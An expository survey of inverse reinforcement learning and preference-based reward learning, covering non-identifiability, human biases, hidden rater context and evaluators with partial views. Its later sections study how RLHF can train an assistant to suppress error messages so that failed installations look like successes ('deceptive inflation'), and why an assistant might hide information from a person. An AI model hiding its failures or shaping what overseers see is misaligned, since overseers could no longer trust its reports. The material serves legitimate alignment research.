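Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. They call these normative assumptions, and they concern what people are likely to value or what counts as reasoning well. Some are very mild. Assuming that the owner does better than chance by the owner's own standards rules out the contrary owner, and assuming that the owner would behave differently with different values rules out the habitual one. Neither assumption is enough to measure v, which still requires some idea of the size and direction of the owner's errors.

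People infer what others want all the time, and their inferences often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share such assumptions. An engineer could try to build these assumptions into a learner, or have it learn them from examples where the reward is known. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. They learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

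Another response is to treat biases as the best use of a limited brain in the environments where humans evolved. That would supply a planner, meaning a model of how people turn goals into actions, without inferring it from their observed behavior. But Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Looking inside a person's reasoning would, in principle, help show what they value. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him and have worked out from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two motives give exactly opposite rewards for winning the hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the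 code could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would have to trust that a variable named after the cards really tracked the cards, and a brain has no named variables to read.

### What an umbrella reveals

Beliefs cause a similar difficulty even when the learner knows exactly how a person reasons. Suppose that a woman takes an umbrella to work on 73% of mornings. Carrying it costs her 1, getting wet costs her L, and she thinks that the chance of rain each morning is p. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, then

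ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 = pL − 1,

so pL is 2. She may expect rain one day in five and hate getting wet (L = 10), or expect it four days in five and mind rather little (L = 2.5). More mornings of the same kind would only give a more exact value for the product.

An assistant with a reliable forecast has to know which woman it is helping. If the chance of rain today is 30%, it should pack the umbrella for the woman with L = 10, because the umbrella is worth 3 to her on average. For the woman with L = 2.5 it is worth only 0.75, less than the trouble of carrying it. To tell which woman it is helping, the assistant could ask her how likely she thought rain was, or show her different forecasts and see how her choices changed. It could also assume that her beliefs match the weather records, but then it would mistake any error in her beliefs for a difference in what she wants.

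A person can be unsure about values as well as facts. An owner who thinks the vase is equally likely to be a family heirloom worth 40 or a worthless copy will steer the same way as one who knows it is worth 20. The two can be told apart only if someone offers to find out whether the vase is an heirloom. Learning that it was worthless would let the unsure owner clean fast and gain 0.9 an evening, so the offer is worth 0.45 an evening to the unsure owner and nothing to the other.

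### Tests for people with private information

Economists have tests for whether any set of values could explain a person's choices. The classic result, Afriat's theorem, is that a finite list of prices and purchases fits a person who maximises some utility function, in which more of anything is better, if and only if the choices contain no contradictory cycle. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies these tests to IRL, aiming to infer from a radar's responses whether it is pursuing a goal, and which one.

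For example, suppose a shopper buys three apples for $6 on a day when three pears cost $3, and on another day buys three pears for $6 when three apples cost $3. Each time, the shopper could have bought the other fruit for half the price. No fixed utility function in which more is better can explain both purchases. If the list passes, the theorem also provides utility functions that fit it, but they are never unique, because only the order in which they rank the bundles matters.

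But the shopper may have heard on the first day that the pears were bruised. A test that allows for this needs a record of what the person could not see at the time, which in the umbrella case is whether it rained. Suppose that it rained on 40% of the mornings when the woman took the umbrella and on 10% of the others, and that each morning she chose the better option given whatever private forecast she had. If her beliefs are right on average, carrying the umbrella must have been worth it on average on the mornings when she took it, so 0.4L ≥ 1. Leaving it must have been worth it on average on the others, so 0.1L ≤ 1. L is therefore between 2.5 and 10, and an observer can work this out without seeing her forecasts. If it had rained more often on the mornings when she left the umbrella at home than on the mornings when she took it, no positive L would fit, and she would have failed the test.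 An observer could not tell from the failure whether her beliefs or her choices were to blame.

Krishnamurthy also considers Bayesian agents that choose how much to find out before they act. The woman may study the forecast before a wedding and only glance at the sky before a trip to the shops. Her effort is hidden too, but it cancels out when the two occasions are compared, because her total effort would have been the same if she had glanced before the wedding and studied before the shops. So if she chooses her effort well, this swap cannot have improved her decisions overall. Like the contradictory cycles in Afriat's theorem, an improving swap would show that no utility function of the assumed kind fits her choices.

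All of these tests assume that a person maximises something. Someone with the opposite values who always chose what they valued least would produce the same record, and so would also pass. Afriat's theorem rules out such a person only by assuming that more is better.

### Hidden knowledge and long-term plans

Real records seldom include what a person knew. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on what can go wrong with IRL, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, have picked up the wrong bottle, or want the side effects. A learner may also infer that a person who keeps forgetting passwords enjoys resetting them. Researchers have since tested learners that infer false beliefs along with goals.

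Mistakes about which actions were available to a person have similar effects. If a learner wrongly assumes that someone could have taken an action, it may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that errors about the available options are catastrophic in some cases.

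Steinhardt and Evans also explain why a learner that predicts behaviour well may still be wrong about the goal. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person likes boring tasks will be right on 99 days. A model that has the right goal but mispredicts two days, because it is slightly wrong about the plan, will be right on only 98. Choosing the more accurate model would therefore give the wrong values. Giving more weight to the few predictions that depend on the goal could help, but someone has to identify them first.

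Long plans are also hard to detect in the data that companies collect. Websites often have data on many people, but only for a short time each. If some of them are studying and others are relaxing, they may have different goals, or they may be at different stages of pursuing the same goal. Even a site with years of data on one person may have a record of every evening of study but not of the exam it was for.

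### People who change their minds

In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and finishing earlier is slightly better. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. Alice cares about the task but puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes she is rational apart from random errors assigns a very high probability to her not caring. When she finally does the work, the model treats the whole episode as random error, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows that she may give extra weight to the present never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

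Psychologists often describe this weighting as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value instead of γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits afterwards 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home.

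Besides the rewards and the discounting, what the person does depends on whether they stick to plans and, if not, whether they expect to change their mind. Someone who sticks to plans will exercise. Someone who changes their mind without expecting to will buy the membership and then go home, while someone who expects to will go home without buying it. An observer who sees this last person walk past the gym can't tell whether they get nothing from exercise or want it but expect to give up.

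Skalse and Abate set out three models of how such people choose, and prove that in general even a perfect record of their behaviour is not enough to identify the best policy. This is worse than with noisy choices and exponential discounting, where the remaining ambiguity was harmless as long as the environment stayed the same. It is also less clear what the best policy would be, because exponential discounting is the only kind under which a person's plans never change merely because time has passed. With any other kind, a robot meant to help would have to decide whether to follow the preference the person had when buying the membership or their later preference to go home.

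### How wrong a model of a person may be

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a discouraging result and a reassuring one. In both, parameters θ determine the reward, and the learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely under its model. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the real and modelled probabilities of the person's actions.

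The discouraging result concerns actions on a continuous scale. Hong and colleagues show that for any dataset and any model, there could be a person whose behavior differs from the model by only a tiny KL divergence, yet who makes the squared error in θ more than half of the largest possible value. Suppose the owner sets the robot's speed with a dial and the record contains 50 exact settings. The owner might behave just as the model predicts, except that under one particular θ there are extra spikes of probability at exactly those 50 settings. If the spikes are narrow enough, they contain almost no probability, so the KL divergence is tiny. Yet that θ makes the record far more likely than any other does, and a learner whose model lacks the spikes will choose a different one. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because someone would have to design the spikes around the data.

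The reassuring result needs the probabilities to change smoothly with the reward. More exactly, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least c. Hong and colleagues then prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average is over the states that the person visits. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average. Roughly, the condition means that making the vase more valuable never makes the owner start to favour fast cleaning again. That sounds natural, but they found a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

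They also give upper limits on the divergence for particular biases, though these can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is a KL divergence of 4 for a person whose beliefs about where actions lead are off by a total of 0.01 in probability. A model would have a divergence of about 4 if it gave a 2% chance to something the person always did.

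Ten people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, while the learner tried to infer the position of the landing pad. The players tended to neglect gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players as a group, then gave the learner models that mixed this policy with a nearly optimal one. The error in the inferred position shrank as the share of the human policy grew. This is encouraging, but increasing that share moves a model directly towards the human policy, and correcting one bias at a time may not.

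Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine θ uniquely, but records of choices often don't. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses both this problem and errors in the model of behaviour. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes inaccurate.

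The earlier record of an owner who mostly cleans when the robot's battery is charged and docks when it is low shows why the kind of error matters. A learner that has β wrong by some positive factor will get every reward wrong by a constant factor, apart from potential shaping, and the best policy will be the same. Now suppose that the learner has β right but thinks that the discount factor is 0.8 when it is 0.9. One reward function that fits the record perfectly under this mistake makes a charged battery worth 30 less than a low one:

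| Battery | Reward for cleaning | Reward for docking |
|---|---|---|
| Charged | −30.22 | −7.61 |
| Low | −1.61 | 23.78 |

With the correct discount factor of 0.9, the best policy for these rewards is never to dock. From a low battery, alternating between docking and cleaning is worth −18.0, and cleaning every evening is worth −16.1. The robot would do the opposite of what the owner does on most low-battery evenings. The same thing happens with a smaller mistake, a discount factor of 0.89, if a charged battery is worth 300 less. A limit on the rewards that comes from another source can prevent this. If the robot's maker can show that the two battery levels differ in value by at most 20, a mistake of 0.1 in the discount factor can't change the best policy.

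### Raters who differ in unrecorded ways

Developers who train a reward model on comparisons usually combine many people's judgements and drop the record of who made each one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or private information. Their main theorem shows what the standard method learns when it ignores hidden context.

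The method gives each option a score and fits the scores to the comparisons with the Boltzmann formula. If every pair is compared equally often and the number of comparisons is unlimited, the best-fitting scores make each option's average predicted rate of winning equal to its actual average, so an option that wins more often on average gets a higher score. (This ignores a small penalty on large scores, which does not affect the theorem.) Ranking options by their average rate of winning is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it.

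An example from their proofs shows how this can differ from what is best on average. Suppose the residents of a building compare three cleaning plans for a shared robot, and each resident always picks the plan worth more to them.

| Share of residents | Value of plan A | Value of plan B | Value of plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
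| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Plan A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of residents prefer it to plan B and 60% prefer it to plan C. But B beats C 90% of the time, which gives B a higher Borda count than A. The fitted scores are about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C, so a robot trained on them would choose B.

Residents who understood this could change the result by lying. If just over a tenth of all residents, drawn from those who like A best, claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall below A's and the robot would choose A. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is well known for giving voters an incentive to lie in this way.

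Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the method does rank options by their average value if the hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to every option, under a mild condition on that distribution. Ordinary random mistakes might fit this description, but differences between people often don't. In their example of a college-advice chatbot, information about grants for low-income students is a small nuisance to most users and extremely valuable to a few, and the comparisons give too little weight to the gain for those few.

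No other way of processing the comparisons can fix this in general. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone, while option B is worth either 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest. The raters split evenly in both cases, but B's average value is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of values for each option rather than a single score. In simulations, the model identified the options whose value depended on something hidden. Developers can use it to detect disagreement among their raters. However, it must assume a form for the distribution of values, and it treats the values of the two options in a comparison as independent, although the same person holds both.

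Recording who made each judgement would separate the three groups in the building but would not reveal how much plan A was worth to the largest group. If those residents valued it at 4 instead of 10, every comparison would be the same, but plan A's average value would be 2.4 and plan B would be the better choice.

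## What theory says when evaluators see only part of an AI system's work

Someone who rates a software assistant often sees only a log or a final message and has to guess the rest, whereas the residents who compared cleaning plans knew what each plan would do. Lang and colleagues work out what ordinary RLHF learns from such an evaluator, and how much any method could learn from the same judgements.

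### From a partial view to a wrong objective

In their model, the assistant sees the complete state of the computer. The evaluator sees only the output of an observation function O, such as one line in a log, and several states may produce the same line. After a trajectory s, the evaluator uses the sequence of observations O(s) to form a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible trajectory. The belief matrix B holds these probabilities, with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each trajectory. If G lists the true returns of all trajectories, then B·G lists the returns that the evaluator expects after each sequence of observations.

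The evaluator follows the Boltzmann formula, but with expected returns in place of true ones. Ordinary RLHF ignores this difference and takes an opinion of the log for an opinion of the trajectory behind it. With unlimited comparisons it therefore learns, up to a constant,

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

A policy trained on this result maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the trajectories it produces, but the evaluator wants it to maximise J, the average of G. The derivation works only if each state always produces the same observation. If observations vary at random, the recorded frequencies are averages of several Boltzmann probabilities, and usually no list of returns fits them exactly. Lang and colleagues extend the conclusion to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

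### The hidden error message

In the main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which always works and is worth 1. It can then stop, install CUDA (Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics cards) with normal logging, or install CUDA with the error messages suppressed, so that a failure leaves no trace. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The evaluator would deduct a further r for a hidden failure.

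If the log ends with the driver, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Let h be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure, and p the probability that the installation works.

| Choice after the driver | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| Install, normal logging | 15p − 4 | 15p − 4 |
| Install, errors hidden | 11 − (1 − p)(15 + r) | 11 − (1 − p)(10 + h(5 + r)) |

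Suppose p and h are both one half and r is 1. The true values are 1, 3.5 and 3, so the assistant should install CUDA with normal logging. The apparent values are −2, 3.5 and 4.5, so RLHF produces an assistant that hides its errors. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this, because hiding looks better than normal logging only while h is below 5/(5 + r), which is about 83% here.

An evaluator's suspicion also causes problems when the installation is unlikely to work. If p is 10%, the assistant should stop after the driver, since that is worth 1 and an attempt with normal logging is worth −2.5. But if h is 90%, stopping has an apparent value of −4.4, because the evaluator suspects a hidden failure. RLHF then produces an assistant that tries to install CUDA with normal logging and fails nine times out of ten. No level of suspicion would lead RLHF to produce an assistant that stops. As long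 as the installation has some chance of working, a hidden attempt looks better than stopping, because it leads either to the same log or to a visible success.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define an error for each of these two failures. A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. The averages of these errors over the trajectories that a policy π produces are E⁺(π) and E⁻(π), respectively.

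A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value J are both lower, meaning that it gives up some real value to correct an unfavourable impression. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

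Compared with the truly best policy, the assistant that hides its errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. The assistant that attempts the hopeless installation lowers the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0, but it also lowers true value by 3.5.

Their theorem covers any case in which the two objectives disagree. Take a policy π* that is best under J but not under J_obs, and a policy π′ that is best under J_obs but not under J. If observations are deterministic, π′ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The reason is short. The two errors account for the whole difference between appearance and truth, so for every policy

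J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Moving from π* to π′ raises J_obs and lowers J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must rise. This means E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

The theorem identifies what form RLHF's errors take, but not how often they occur. The definitions don't require the assistant to intend anything, so even a table of actions can satisfy them. A policy that looks better than it is can still be the best one, and a policy that looks worse than it is can still be inferior. Lang and colleagues construct an example of each.

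J_obs would equal J for an evaluator who knew the exact policy, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly, even if that evaluator observed nothing. Knowing that the assistant always suppresses errors, such an evaluator would set h to 1, and the apparent value of suppressing them would fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. In later experiments, language models misled evaluators who were short of time.

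### Correcting for the evaluator's view

A learner that knows B can fit the returns to the evaluator's expectations instead of treating those expectations as facts. Lang and colleagues tried this with a synthetic evaluator on the CUDA task and on another in which an assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for it.

Normal logging on the second task records only errors, so the log is the same whether the agent installs NumPy successfully or stops after installing Python. A verbose option also records success, but the evaluator dislikes the long log. Relative to stopping after Python, a successful NumPy installation is worth 5 with normal logging and 4 with verbose logging, and a failure is worth −1. The learner received the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories, and the researchers then computed the best policy for the rewards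 the learner had inferred.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief when the log ends after the first package | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with B | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Normal logging | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Normal logging | Normal logging |
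| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose logging | Normal logging | Normal logging |

Ordinary RLHF failed in every case. In the third case, the assistant didn't install NumPy but got credit for a quiet success, which counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Using B gave the best policy in three of the four cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second case to luck. Their theory had predicted that the evaluator's choices would not be enough to determine the best policy in either CUDA case.

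### What remains ambiguous when beliefs are known

To see why, let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward function into the returns of all trajectories. Its image, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some reward function could produce. The kernel of B, ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that leave all of the evaluator's expectations unchanged.

Suppose that a return function G̃ predicts exactly the same choices as the true G. The Boltzmann formula lets the learner recover every difference between two expected returns, so B·G̃ and B·G can differ only by a constant c. Each row of B sums to one, so adding c to every return adds c to every expectation. It follows that B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0, and therefore

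G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in both ker B and im Γ.

The second condition holds because both G̃ and G come from reward functions. Conversely, adding any such G′ does not change any choice probability. The ambiguity is therefore ker B ∩ im Γ. If the evaluator sees everything, B is the identity matrix and only the constant remains ambiguous, as in the earlier comparisons of whole trajectories.

Suppose a robot has to clear a child's drawings off a table. It can put them in a drawer, throw them away, or leave them in a neat stack at the table's edge. The evaluator sees a bare table whether the robot put the drawings in a drawer or threw them away, and considers the two equally likely.

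| | Drawer | Bin | Stack | Expected, bare table | Expected, stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Evaluator 2 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The two evaluators always give the same feedback, but the robot should stack the drawings for the first and use the drawer for the second. A third evaluator, who wants the drawings gone and has returns of 0, 12 and 8, would also give that feedback. If returns can't be negative, stacking falls short of the best action by at most 4, while either of the other actions could fall short by 12.

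Ordinary RLHF would infer returns of 6, 6 and 8 here and choose the stack. A learner that used B correctly but happened to settle on 12, 0 and 8 would choose the drawer, and would get a return of 0 if the evaluator wanted the drawings gone. Lang and colleagues give a similar example where some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than maximising J_obs. Knowing B therefore doesn't guarantee improvement unless the learner also chooses cautiously among the return functions that fit the feedback.

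On the CUDA task, the ambiguity arises because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The true return is 11 either way. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, returns of 111 with suppression and −89 without it fit the feedback just as well, because they also average 11, but they make suppression the best choice.

### When the ambiguity disappears

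If two trajectories look alike to the evaluator, there are fewer possible sequences of observations than trajectories, so B has more columns than rows and ker B must contain a nonzero vector. The restriction to im Γ can still resolve the ambiguity, because the same rewards also appear in trajectories that the evaluator can tell apart.

On the NumPy task, the only two trajectories that look alike in the log are a quiet success and stopping after Python. The log also shows when the assistant tries NumPy before Python and fails, and when it does nothing. By comparing these two cases, the learner can work out that a failed attempt is worth 1 less than stopping. It can then add 1 to the return of a failed attempt after Python, which it can also see, to get the return of stopping after Python. If the evaluator thinks the ambiguous log has a 10% chance of being a quiet success, and rates that log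 0.5 above the known value of stopping, a quiet success must be worth 0.5/0.1, or 5, more than stopping.

Random noise can do less harm than a blind spot. Suppose a sensor tells the evaluator whether the drawings went into the drawer or the bin, and is right 90% of the time. With equal prior probabilities, an evaluator whose returns were 12 and 0 would expect 10.8 after one report and 1.2 after the other, while an evaluator whose returns were equal would expect 6 after either, so the feedback would now distinguish the two evaluators. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise preserves enough information for B to be invertible, the feedback determines the returns up to a constant, even if the learner doesn't know what the evaluator saw on each occasion. The proof assumes that the evaluator is a Bayesian reasoner who gives every trajectory a nonzero prior probability.

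A learner will never know B exactly, so Lang and colleagues also prove a robustness theorem for the case without ambiguity. If the assumed matrix differs from B by at most a small ρ, the error in the inferred returns is at most

ρ × ‖G‖ × Q,

where ‖G‖ is the size of the true return function and Q is a polynomial that grows as the problem comes closer to being ambiguous. The theorem also limits the regret of the resulting policy.

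How small ρ has to be depends on the task. In the last row of the table above, a learner that assumed the evaluator expected a quiet success 11% of the time, instead of 10%, would value a quiet success at 4.5 instead of 5 and still choose normal logging. If it assumed anything above 12.5%, it would value a quiet success at less than 4 and choose verbose logging, which is the same mistake ordinary RLHF makes.

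### Belief models that need not be exact

Nobody could write down B for a real task, because it would need a probability for every possible course of events given every possible log, and people don't form beliefs of that kind. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead describe the evaluator's beliefs through features, such as how clean the floor is and whether the vase is broken. The true return of a trajectory is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes that feature. The evaluator's rating is the same weighted sum, but over the features the evaluator believes are present. This model also covers an evaluator who sees everything but lacks the skill to judge it, such as someone checking a proof of a difficult theorem.

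Suppose an evaluator with a clear view gives a clean floor a score of 10 if the vase is intact and −10 if it is broken. A broken vase therefore has a weight of −20. Later, the robot cleans the floor but breaks the vase behind the sofa. The evaluator believes the vase is intact and gives a score of 10. A learner with access to the evaluator's belief treats this as another rating of a clean floor with an intact vase. If it also has access to what really happened, it scores the outcome −10.

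This worked because the evaluator had once knowingly judged a broken vase. More generally, Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity about returns. This holds if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believed were present. Ratings from a deceived evaluator therefore do no harm as long as the learner recognises them and has enough other ratings to determine the weights on the features.

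The learner also needn't know the evaluator's own list of features. Lang and Forré define one belief model as covering another if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the other allows. The learner can use a complete model that covers the true one in its place. They show that a model covers the evaluator's when some linear translation turns the model's features into the evaluator's features and is consistent with what the evaluator believes about each observation. For example, if an evaluator dislikes mess, and mess is the amount of crumbs plus the amount of dust, a model with separate features for crumbs and dust covers the evaluator's model.

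Richer models are safer in this respect, but they make completeness harder to achieve. If crumbs and dust always appeared in equal amounts, a learner with a single feature for mess could infer its weight from one rating, but a learner with separate features could infer only their combined weight and could not determine how to handle dust alone. Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to adapt large pretrained models to supply the features, since researchers can already translate some of those models' internal representations linearly into concepts that people understand. Such a model would have a great many features, so learning their weights might require many different ratings.

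### When the learner also has to guess the state

In both of these theories, the learner knows what really happened, but a chatbot that can't observe its user's mood or goals doesn't. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that fits a POMDP to records of actions and observations, uses it to compute a belief about the hidden state at each step, and then fits a reward function to comparisons. They assume that the comparisons follow the Boltzmann formula for the returns expected under the correct beliefs, so only the learner's beliefs can be wrong.

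To update its belief, the learner predicts the next state from its current belief and the action, then reweights each state by how likely that state was to produce the new observation. An error in the fitted model distorts both calculations at every update, and the reweighting can magnify earlier errors. Suppose one version of the model puts the probability of a fault at 1% and another puts it at 2%. After an observation that is 99 times as likely with a fault as without one, the probabilities become 50% and 67%.

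Zolnouri and Cayci's mixing condition keeps these errors from growing without limit. For any two states and the same action, add up the smaller of the two probabilities of reaching each next state. The lowest such total is κ_P, which is 1 if the current state has no influence on the next and 0 if some pair of states can never lead to the same place. κ_Φ measures in the same way how far the observations from different states overlap. The condition is

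α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

The expected error in the belief after t steps is then at most c(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), where c is proportional to the errors in the fitted model. In the four-state example, κ_P is 0.71 and κ_Φ is 0.32, which gives an α of 0.88. The expected error can therefore grow to at most about eight times the contribution of a single step. Observations that overlap more make the condition easier to meet because they are less likely to magnify a small disagreement.

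This guarantee does not cover permanent damage, although designers would most want it to cover lasting harm that stays out of sight. When the robot cleans carefully, a broken vase stays broken and an intact one stays intact, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1 whatever the observations are. The belief may still be accurate, because Zolnouri and Cayci prove only that their condition is sufficient, and they acknowledge that it can be too strict when events are nearly deterministic.

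The error in the belief then passes into the reward estimate. For N comparisons and an average belief error ε that is not too large, the bound has roughly the form

error in reward parameters ≤ A/√N + C√ε.

Collecting more comparisons shrinks the first term but does not directly reduce the second. Halving the second term requires a model of the hidden state good enough to cut the belief error to a quarter. Because this is an upper bound, the actual error could keep falling where the bound levels off. The bound can also be very loose, because both A and C contain the factor 2 + eᴰ + e⁻ᴰ, where D is the largest difference in return that the model allows between two trajectories. When D is 10, this factor is about 22,000.

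All of this assumes that records of observations can reveal the right hidden-state model, and often they can't. Suppose a user is either satisfied or frustrated, and both are equally likely at the start. Swapping the two labels throughout the model doesn't change the messages it predicts, but it assigns the satisfied user's reward to the frustrated one. Or if the user writes equally polite messages in both moods, any rate of change between moods fits the record, however long the conversation. Zolnouri and Cayci exclude the second problem by assuming that the observations determine the model's parameters near the true ones. They avoid the first by starting the estimation from a guess already close to the truth. Someone has to supply that guess, or independent evidence about which state is which.

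### Why a well-meaning assistant might hide something

The assistant that suppressed its errors did so because it had the wrong objective. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant with exactly the person's objective may also have reason to hide something. They extend the assistance game to a world that neither player fully sees. An action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effects and immediate reward but given the person a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first by dropping details or adding noise, but couldn't produce the first from the second.

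An assistant may interfere with a person's observations to pass on something it knows. Suppose a person has to choose between two programs, and only the assistant knows which one is safe. The safe program is worth 10 to the person and the other is worth nothing. The assistant can't send messages, but it can display either a full log or a shortened one, and the full log contains a tip worth 1. If the assistant always displays the full log, the person has to guess and gets 6 on average. If the person and the assistant have agreed that a full log means the first program and a shortened log means the second, the person gets 10.5 on average. This is the best pair of policies, and it has the assistant shorten the log half the time.

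This appears to contradict a classic theorem that information never harms a single decision-maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by judging the assistant's entire policy instead of its separate actions. They prove that, judged this way, some optimal pair of policies is always free of interference. In the example, the person gains more from what they can infer from the choice of log than they lose from the missing tip. If the assistant could also send a message naming the safe program, it could display the full log every time and the person would get 11.

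An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees in order to find out what she wants. Suppose a woman likes either sweet or savoury snacks, and the assistant doesn't know which. It offers her one of each today and will then order ten more on its own. A snack she likes is worth 2 to her and the other kind nothing, and the fresher of today's two is worth 3 extra. If labels show which one is fresher, she takes it whatever her taste, and the assistant learns nothing. If the assistant removes the labels, she takes the kind she likes, and the assistant learns which to order. On average, removing the labels loses her 0.5 today and gains her 10 from the later orders.

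The incentive depends on her choosing only for today's benefit. Emmons and colleagues prove that it disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences. If she told the assistant her taste, she could take the fresher snack today and still get the right orders later. If she played optimally, she would choose the kind she likes even when the labels favour the other, because she would understand what her choice teaches the assistant.

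Emmons and colleagues' remaining reason for an assistant to hide information is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and chooses between an option worth nothing and one equally likely to be worth 1 or 9. The second option is always better, but if she knows it is worth only 1, she rejects it 27% of the time. With full information she gets 4.86 on average. If the assistant hides the value, she expects 5, almost always accepts, and gets 4.97 on average. A channel for stating preferences would not help, since the assistant already knows which option she should take. But the calculation takes the Boltzmann formula literally, and a real person might respond to missing information by becoming suspicious or refusing to choose.

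Interference of this kind doesn't necessarily give anyone false beliefs. If the person knows the assistant's policy, she can allow for what it hides, and her probabilities remain accurate on average even though she is less certain. Lang and colleagues' immune evaluator relied on the same knowledge. A person who doesn't know the policy can't tell from a shortened log whether the assistant is signalling to her, testing her preferences or covering up a failure.

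### Comparing rival systems

An evaluator who can't judge one system's work might have two systems compete and try to pick the better-informed one. This can work even if the evaluator knows less than either system, as long as the outcome eventually becomes visible.

Suppose two systems inspect each new installation and state the probability that the program will run. The evaluator can't read the logs but will try the program the next day. Half of all installations work. One system knows only this and always states 50%. The other reads the logs and states either 90% or 10%, and the programs run at those rates. The evaluator scores each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The first system averages 0.25 and the second 0.09, and after enough installations the evaluator can identify the better-informed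 system from the scores alone. With this kind of score, a forecaster who uses extra information correctly never does worse on average.

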